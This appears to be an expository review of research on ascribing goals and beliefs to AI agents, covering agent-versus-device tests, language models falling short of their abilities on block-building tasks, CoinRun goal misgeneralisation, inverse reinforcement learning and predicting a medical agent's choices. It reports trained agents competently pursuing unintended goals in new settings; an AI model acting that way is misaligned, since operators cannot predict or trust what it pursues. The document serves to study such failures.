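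When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test overwhelmingly favoured the device description. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent description by odds of about 940 to 1. It also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that should have taken 36, because the balloon was so hard to reach that arriving at all was strong evidence for that description. The test classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. A rule to turn whenever there is a wall ahead predicts its behaviour just as well as a desire to avoid walls, which is close to Bennett's objection to the thermostat. After 100 random moves, the test gave "device" a probability of 0.92, although neither description predicted the moves well.

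In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and switched to another on the way. A model of an agent with one fixed goal predicted its path less well than the device description did. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability that falls as the run goes on, and the agent description predicted the path much better than the device description. This captures a little of what Bratman meant by commitment, since the agent can change its mind but seldom does. It leaves out his requirement that the agent have a reason for changing.

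The test can also favour the agent description for a system that only reacts. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. However, the result depends on which devices and goals the observer includes and how probable the observer considers each one beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

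### A goal for every deterministic system

Both tests take the maze as known and infer only what the system wants. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) also treats the system's beliefs as unknown. This makes the problem harder, because a mouse that runs away from cheese may dislike cheese, or may like it and believe it is on the other side.

McGregor and colleagues describe a system as a stochastic process that receives a sensor reading at each step and produces an action with some probability. An observer then imagines an environment that receives the actions, returns sensor readings, and may register a success at each step. The system never receives the success signal. If its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment, the observer may consistently ascribe that environment to it. The imagined environment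 represents the system's beliefs and goal together, and it need not resemble the system's real environment.

On this definition, an observer can ascribe some goal and beliefs to any system. In the trivial case, the observer imagines an environment where success is equally likely whatever the system does. McGregor and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic system there is an imagined environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. They construct one where any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A mouse that always turns left could then be described as believing that a single right turn would rule out success.

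They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and say it poses a challenge for tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. If every deterministic system is ideal for some goal, then finding a goal that fits doesn't show that the system is special. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by considering only four goals in a known grid. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by not allowing the utility function to score the system's own actions. Otherwise, any deterministic policy could get the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does, so they think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot rank permissible ascriptions, and suspect that limits on a system's memory or reasoning may eventually provide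 a way to do so.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid the problem by asking whether a policy is nearly optimal for many goals, especially sparse ones that reward only a few states. In one version, they compare the probability of getting a policy by optimising for a random reward function with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. They trained a classifier to estimate the ratio of these probabilities in thousands of small artificial environments. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, because optimised policies tended to move. The classifier could therefore misclassify a system whose goal is to stay put, though Dennett's lectern example suggests that ascribing such a goal is often of little use.

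More encouragingly, McGregor and colleagues show that if an observer may ascribe certain beliefs and a goal to a system now, a suitably updated version will still be permissible after the next observation. The observer updates the ascription by Bayes' rule, but must also assume that the system has not succeeded yet. Even a system that has probably succeeded, but cannot tell, should act as though it hasn't, because its actions no longer matter if it has. The observer can therefore interpret what the system is trying to do consistently over time, although this may fail for a system with limited memory.

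### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise the whole project in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, mostly by altering the mouse's maze. First they remove the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting the cheese, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it, and that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

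The definition already covers the case where all policies attain the same average utility. The most random of these policies is uniform guessing, and the family contains no other policy. Its best member therefore predicts no better than uniform guessing, and every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this result in a footnote but reply that all the mice are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, and 0 is the right score for all of them if the score represents evidence. But a mouse searching for cheese in an empty maze also scores 0. To detect what it wants, researchers would have to put cheese in the maze on some runs or, as McGregor and colleagues do, allow for the mouse's mistaken belief that cheese is there.

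They next replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, and concede that the definition may already handle this case. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They are less sure about this case, because the mouse's choices can lead through different states to the same utility. But MacDermott and colleagues' proof for outcomes an agent can't influence requires only that all policies do equally well. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the score is 0 again. If it also depends on how quickly the mouse gets there, some policies may do better than others, and the researcher is testing for a different goal.

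Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is much harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. In a maze where these always coincide, they all get the same score. Researchers can separate some of these goals by experiment, for instance by putting cheddar on one side and cream cheese on the other, but each experiment settles only the distinctions that someone thought to test. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions affect some final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. A mouse that wants cheese only to avoid starving next week would therefore score at least as high for getting the cheese as for surviving, so the score can't show which of them it wants for its own sake.

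The objection about a second mouse also partly stands. If two mice compete for the cheese, each may base its move on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use can't contain loops, so they can't show each mouse's choice depending on the other's. Game theory has methods for this, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that these methods require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating and what they know, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Researchers could still fix one mouse's policy, treat it as part of the maze, and score the other mouse, but the result would only describe how that mouse behaves towards that particular rival.

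Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault. Their result is weak evidence about methods that read a network's activations while it runs. Xu and Rivera read the activations of a language model, Llama 2, and could distinguish versions trained with sparse feedback from versions trained with dense feedback, even on a new set of problems. This shows that the activations carry information about how the model was trained, which is not enough to show that they encode a goal.

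Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these objections that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. I think the second claim is right and the first is too strong. Once researchers have fixed the maze, the possible moves and the class of utility functions, they will all calculate the same number, which may be lower than any of them expected. Dennett claims the same kind of objectivity for the intentional stance. The objections do show that a score is meaningless without those choices. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

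MacDermott and colleagues raise a limitation that may matter more to an operator. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they therefore spend their time in different parts of the maze. A high score in familiar situations doesn't guarantee that the same goal will predict the system's behaviour in a new one.

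### Lack of ability and lack of effort

The mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time may not care very much about cheese, or it may care a great deal and have poor eyesight. Both mice have the same β and the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a language model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. Their measure is

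GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

where each result is an average. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0. For example, if random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 17 cm, and the model actually builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

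It is hard to find out what a model could have achieved, so Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test the model on each part separately. In their simplest task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three, four or five. It doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes, with a random error of about 10 per cent each time. In a separate test, they ask the model only to find the height of one block, and record how far off it is. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it thinks are tallest. They take the average height of its towers as the result the model would get if it used its full ability.

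In a second task, the model knows the heights and only has to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. A third task requires it to build those towers as well, while the environment sometimes replaces the model's action with a random one or interrupts with an extract from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of these, so the model has to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

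Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all now well behind the newest models. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

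GPT-4o showed the clearest gap between ability and effort. It built towers to order almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers. Because it had more ability than they did, a similar result gave it a lower score. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same task imperfectly but scored very high, since they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

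The length of the conversation did not fully explain why the models did worse on the whole task. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it remained well short of its estimated ability.

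The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues counted how many times each model measured a single block, or checked whether it rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model, although all the tests involved blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains.

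The method assumes that a model tries at least as hard on a small task as on a large one. If the model puts little effort into measuring a single block, the test will underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort on the larger task. The method also assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together, since otherwise a failure to plan would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that the models nearly always understood this, though on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

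Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They note that developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. A model that stops after one measurement would get the same score whether it was not trying very hard or was trying to be brief.

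## CoinRun and two goals that fit the same training behaviour

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to collect a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents handle levels they did not see in training.

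In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 CoinRun levels, for 200 million steps of play, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Someone who watched the trained agent play these levels would probably say that it was going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This also happened when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

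### A display that was right until the coin moved

Suppose the agent had come with a display reading "going for the coin". On the training levels, an operator would have seen the agent reach the coin repeatedly and had no reason to doubt the display. Once the coin moved, the display would have been wrong about where the agent was heading.

An operator who checked only whether the agent got the coin might have taken a while to notice. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. That sounds like an agent that is going for the coin and isn't very good at it. However, a script that just switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, because the coin is so often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think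 the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin, so the two papers' rates aren't directly comparable.)

"Heading for the right-hand end" would have been a better display, since it fits the agent's play both before and after the move. But it doesn't distinguish heading for the wall from simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

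The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic guides the policy's training but doesn't choose the moves. Its estimate was highest when the character was just left of the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin did not significantly change the estimate. An engineer who used the critic to infer the agent's goal would therefore have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, but the agent would have run past it.

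### Loss of skill and pursuit of something else

A trained agent can fail in a new situation because its skill doesn't carry over. In slides for a talk on the work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. When the coin was moved instead, the agent kept its skill but used it to reach somewhere other than the coin. They call this second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation and consider it potentially more dangerous than the first, because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results, while an incompetent one only causes accidents.

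Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on Orseau and colleagues' test for distinguishing agents from devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but the test still rates it as more likely to be an agent than a device. They tested this on paths they generated themselves in a 20-by-20 grid. When the path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the calculation gave "agent" a probability of 0.9999. When the path wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the judgement that the CoinRun agent misgeneralises its goal is based on watching it play.

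The researchers found similar failures in other games. In one, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. This was not obviously a mistake, since the training never specified whether colour or shape mattered. An agent trained on mazes with cheese always in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

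The CoinRun result was fairly easy to change. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably at test, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could then cope with coins anywhere. So the network could learn to pursue the coin. "Going for the coin" would have been a good description of such an agent's behaviour even after the coin was moved, although on ordinary levels its play might look much the same as that of the agent that ignored coins.

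### Why more of the same footage doesn't help

An operator might hope to settle the matter by watching more of the original levels. Bayes' rule shows why this fails. The odds between the two goals after watching are

P(coin | footage) / P(end | footage) = [P(coin) / P(end)] × [P(footage | coin) / P(footage | end)]

When the coin is at the end of the level, the best route to the coin is also the best route to the end. An observer who assumes the agent would be equally skilled under either goal will therefore find the footage equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio is 1 whether the footage covers ten levels or 100,000, so the observer's odds between the two goals don't change.

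Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer reward functions from behaviour, have known about this kind of problem for a long time. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

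(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, and P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. P_a gives the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state onwards under the policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's action leads to states at least as good, on average, as those action a would lead to.

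Many rewards pass this test. If every state has a reward of zero, both sides of the condition are zero, so an agent that cares about nothing is consistent with any behaviour. Because the condition is linear, if a reward for the coin and a reward for the end of the level both satisfy it, so does any sum of the two with positive weights. The footage from CoinRun is consistent with an agent that values the coin three times as much as reaching the end of the level, or a tenth as much.

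### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a degree of rationality

This inequality assumes that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption because they aim to infer what people want, and people make systematic mistakes. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases.

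They give the observer every advantage by assuming that she already knows exactly what the agent would do in every state. Even so, she can explain the policy in at least three ways:

- The agent is fully rational. The reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent is fully anti-rational. The reward is −1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
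- The agent is indifferent. The reward is always 0, and the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

The CoinRun agent might love every move it makes, hate every move it makes, or not care. These explanations are all silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Each explanation pairs a goal with a way of choosing actions. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the agent's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three silly pairs consists of the policy plus a few extra instructions, so it is close to the simplest possible.

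A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases. For example, it has to include how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of her social security number, affects what she offers for a box of chocolates, and why it affects her offer for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and present it as a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes one character.

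Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a sensible goal from its opposite. Negating both the planner and the reward takes only a small change to the program and leaves the behaviour the same. So "competently seeks the right-hand end" is about as simple as "hates the right-hand end and does the reverse of what would avoid it".

People routinely agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation alone. MacDermott and colleagues make one such assumption when they rule out utility functions that score an agent's own actions. This excludes the rewards in the first two explanations.

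All of these pairs give the same policy, so the choice among them makes no difference to an operator who only wants to predict the agent's next move, but it matters to someone who wants to improve the agent. One could describe the CoinRun agent as wanting the coin but having a fixed habit of looking for it at the end of the level. (It might also want the coin and falsely believe that the coin is there, which is an ambiguity about beliefs.) If the habit description were right, better search would get the agent to the coin, whereas if the agent simply wanted to reach the end, better search would get it there faster.

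### Choosing where to watch

Amin and Singh still assume that the agent is optimal, and ask what an observer could learn by choosing the environments where she watches it. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the agent's reward. The first is harmless: rescaling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes what an agent does. The second arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Watching it in a different environment can then help tell them apart.

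One of their examples is an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through y when doing so doesn't lengthen its path to x. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then it must value y, and the distances show roughly how much.

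If the observer can arrange the world however she likes, she needs only about 21 experiments to learn how much an agent values each of 100 states. She first pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to that state's partner, which reveals its preference between the two. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, so seven are enough to find it, and another seven find the worst. For every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. She can adjust the gambles for all the states at once, so seven rounds of halving the range of α bring every value to within 0.01.

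No real experimenter has such power, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. They choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. On average, even the best single-maze method misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

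All of this requires the agent to have the same reward in every environment, to know how each environment works and to act optimally in it. These are large assumptions to make about a trained network, and the CoinRun agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar level may not be optimal for any reward. Moving the coin and opening the wall were informative because the agent still played skilfully. When the researchers degraded its view of the game, its failures didn't reveal its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an agent's mistakes are systematic, watching it in more environments may not resolve the ambiguity at all.

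### Taking the value out of the reward

Psychologists who study animal learning use a different test, called outcome devaluation, which changes the value of an outcome and leaves the environment alone. *Place vs. Response Learning* traces its use to Adams, Dickinson and others in the 1980s. A rat might first learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, and later give it access to the lever again. If the rat has stopped pressing, they conclude that it was pressing to get the food. If it presses as before, they call the pressing a habit. Researchers also use the procedure to study how rats run mazes.

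The lever delivers no food during the test. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that the rat might otherwise learn from pressing it, and the experimenters want to see how the rat uses what it has already learned.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version. Mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of liquid food. Before one test, they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a flavour they had never earned by pressing. Mice with only limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other. They were equally full both times, so the difference must have come from the value of that particular flavour.

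In a long series of studies summarised in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, animals responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. But *Expected Value of Control* cites many studies in which actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. An observer therefore can't tell a goal from a habit by the amount of training alone.

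Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain that the test works because a goal, unlike a habit, combines with new knowledge about the world. An animal with a goal will therefore change its behaviour when it learns something relevant, without practising the new behaviour first.

The test works only if the experimenters know which outcome to devalue and the treatment actually makes it less attractive. An animal that keeps pressing may have some other goal that the treatment didn't affect.

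It is hard to see how the CoinRun agent could pass the psychologists' test. Its weights are fixed after training, it has no memory of earlier frames, and the value of the coin is not among its inputs, so engineers have no way to tell it that coins have become worthless. They could retrain it, but it would then learn new actions, which the psychologists take care to prevent. By their standard, running to the right is a habit, no matter how well a goal predicts it. An operator could rely on the display "heading for the right-hand end" in many new levels, but she shouldn't expect the agent to turn back if the end becomes a bad place to be.

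### Newer agents and training methods

Recent work has made goal misgeneralisation easier to prevent in some settings and easier to predict in others. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) first prove why ordinary training permits it. Suppose that the score for each level runs from 0 to 1, and that the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in one training level in a thousand. A policy that ignores the coin and goes to the end then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.001 of the best possible, it can stop with that policy. They prove only that this is possible, and whether it happens depends on what the network learns easily.

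They propose training on the levels where the policy has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level. If a policy ignores the coin, its regret will be highest on levels where the coin has been moved from its usual place. An automatic level designer that searches for high regret will therefore keep producing those levels, even if nobody knows in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. They prove that a policy trained perfectly in this way can't misgeneralise within the range of levels available. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

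The proof works only if trainers can generate levels that separate the two goals and can score those levels correctly. Similarly, engineers whose simulator contained only sea, where the altimeters agree, could not use it to find out which altimeter their aircraft relied on.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without any reward from the new levels. Their algorithm looked at unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate rewards, which amounted to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person then looked at two pictures and made the choice that 100,000 training levels had not settled. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, up from 59.13. The algorithm is proprietary and belongs to a company that employs some of the researchers, and they tested it only on this game.

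Some agents set their own targets and plan how to reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a component that evaluates proposed targets can reject misgeneralised ones before the agent acts on them. Such an agent's targets can be displayed, but the evaluator is also trained and can make mistakes in new situations.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents then trained on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

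The agents might have behaved erratically, since nothing in training had prepared them for a choice. In fact their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines had preferred colour. A rule of thumb from one set of agents may therefore not hold for another.

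Brown and Young also found that goals from the first round of training often survived the second. An agent trained on one object and then on another could still value features of the first, even though they no longer brought any reward. For example, if both objects were red, the agent valued the second object's shape less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could change its final preferences considerably. They could predict an agent's choices in new mazes with good accuracy using a simple model of how a few such values change during training. They chose toy mazes so that they could vary the training systematically, and it is not yet known how well the method works on larger systems. Even in these mazes, a display that showed only the agent's most recent training goal would have left out earlier goals that still affected where it went.

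## What a medical agent's past choices prove about new ones

The CoinRun agent was hard to predict because its behaviour fitted more than one goal. An agent can be just as hard to predict when its goal is known. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to choose treatments, and nobody doubts that it is trying to make patients well. Its choice for a new kind of patient still depends on what it expects each treatment to do, and those expectations may be wrong.

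In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can learn about such expectations by watching the agent. They simplify the observer's task by assuming that she knows the agent's goal, that the agent always chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best, and that its expectations are correct in its training environment. She has to infer only the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes.

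Bellot and colleagues, like Dennett, ascribe beliefs to an agent based on its behaviour. They describe the agent using a world model that would explain its behaviour, and make no claim about how the agent works internally.

### A world model written as rules

They write the world model as a structural causal model, a standard tool in the study of cause and effect. It consists of a list of variables, a rule that computes each variable from other variables and hidden factors, and the probabilities of those hidden factors. For example, one rule might compute a patient's recovery from her treatment, her blood pressure and her general fitness, a hidden factor that nobody has recorded. No variable may affect itself, even indirectly.

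Such a model covers interventions as well as observations. To predict what would happen if a drug held everyone's blood pressure at some level, we replace the rule for blood pressure with that fixed value, keep the other rules and recompute the results. These can differ from what we see in people who already have that blood pressure, because whatever caused it may also affect their recovery.

A belief, on this account, is any probability that follows from the agent's model, such as a probability of 0.8 that a certain treatment will work. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows each decision there. Grounding may be a reasonable assumption for an agent that learned by trial and error. The observer also needs outcomes for every treatment, so the agent must have tried them all before settling on one.

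### Two models behind one record

In their main example, the agent chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if she doesn't. The patients are of five equally common types, which neither the agent nor the observer can see. Here is what happens to each type in training:

| Patient type | Z | Y on treatment 0 | Y on treatment 1 |
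|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the agent generally does better by choosing treatment 1.

The hospital now considers using the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. Among patients whose Z was already 1, treatment 1 worked every time and treatment 0 only half the time, so the record seems to show that the agent will choose treatment 1 again.

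However, the agent could have either of two world models, which I'll call A and B. Both produce exactly the table above, but they disagree about what happens once the drug fixes Z at 1:

| Patient type | A: treatment 0 | A: treatment 1 | B: treatment 0 | B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
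| Average | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent with model A would choose treatment 1, and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change, but disagree about the other types, whose Z was never 1 in training.

In the example, model A is true. An agent with model B would therefore give the new patients treatment 0, expecting it to work for 80 per cent of them, when it works for 20 per cent. The agent would be making the best choice according to its model, and all its beliefs about the effects of treatment in the training environment would have been correct.

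### When a record rules out a choice

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be a mistake under every world model that fits the record. They call the agent strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. With ten, the observer might rule out a dangerous treatment without knowing which of the other nine the agent would choose, which might be enough for the hospital.

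The observer uses the agent's preference gap to see whether she can rule out a treatment. The gap is the average outcome the agent expects from one treatment minus the average it expects from the other. She doesn't know the gap, but she can work out how low it could be.

For the 40 per cent of patients whose Z was already 1, the drug changes nothing and the record still applies. For the other 60 per cent, a model that fits the record can predict any outcome. Treatment 1 worked for all of the first group, so the agent may expect it to work for between 40 and 100 per cent of the new patients. Treatment 0 worked for half of the first group, or 20 per cent of all patients, so the agent may expect it to work for between 20 and 80 per cent. In the worst case for treatment 1, it works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 works for 80 per cent, as in model B.

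The paper's first theorem generalises this reasoning. If the agent has no other information about the patient, the smallest possible gap between a decision d and an alternative d* is

smallest gap = P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1

Here z is the value that the new condition imposes, and P_d is the probability in training when the agent chooses d. The observer can rule out d* if and only if this number is positive for some d. (The full version also allows for what the agent observes about each patient, which makes the formula longer.) In the example, the results are:

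- For treatment 1 over treatment 0, 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.
- For treatment 0 over treatment 1, 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8.

Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. But the record narrows the possible range of the gap in favour of treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

She could have learned more if the new condition had been common in training. If Z had been 1 for 80 per cent of the original patients, with the same success rates among them, the smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 would have been 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and she could have ruled out treatment 0. With these success rates, she could do so whenever Z was 1 for more than two thirds of the patients. The aircraft trained over the sea never had land beneath it, so even if its operator knew its goal, both probabilities in the formula would be zero and the smallest gap would be −1 for every pair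 of actions.

The formula doesn't include how often the agent chose each treatment. Given the assumptions, its past choices follow from the outcomes, so counting them gives the observer no further information about its beliefs. Data from more patients of the same kind doesn't help either, since the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

### Other changes and weaker assumptions

The second drug is an unusually simple change, because everyone knows exactly what it does to blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues also consider less clearly defined changes, and agents that don't fully satisfy their assumptions. These are the lower bounds they find on the two preference gaps:

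| Situation | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Z is 1 for 90 per cent of a new population | −0.55 | −1 |
| The drug fixes Z, but the agent's beliefs are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The drug fixes Z, but the agent pursues a related measure of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about Z has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

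The last row follows from a general result. If the agent knows only that the causes of some variable have changed, it may interpret the change in any way, so its past choices don't rule out any new choice. This could happen when a hospital in another region adopts the agent and warns it that the patients are different.

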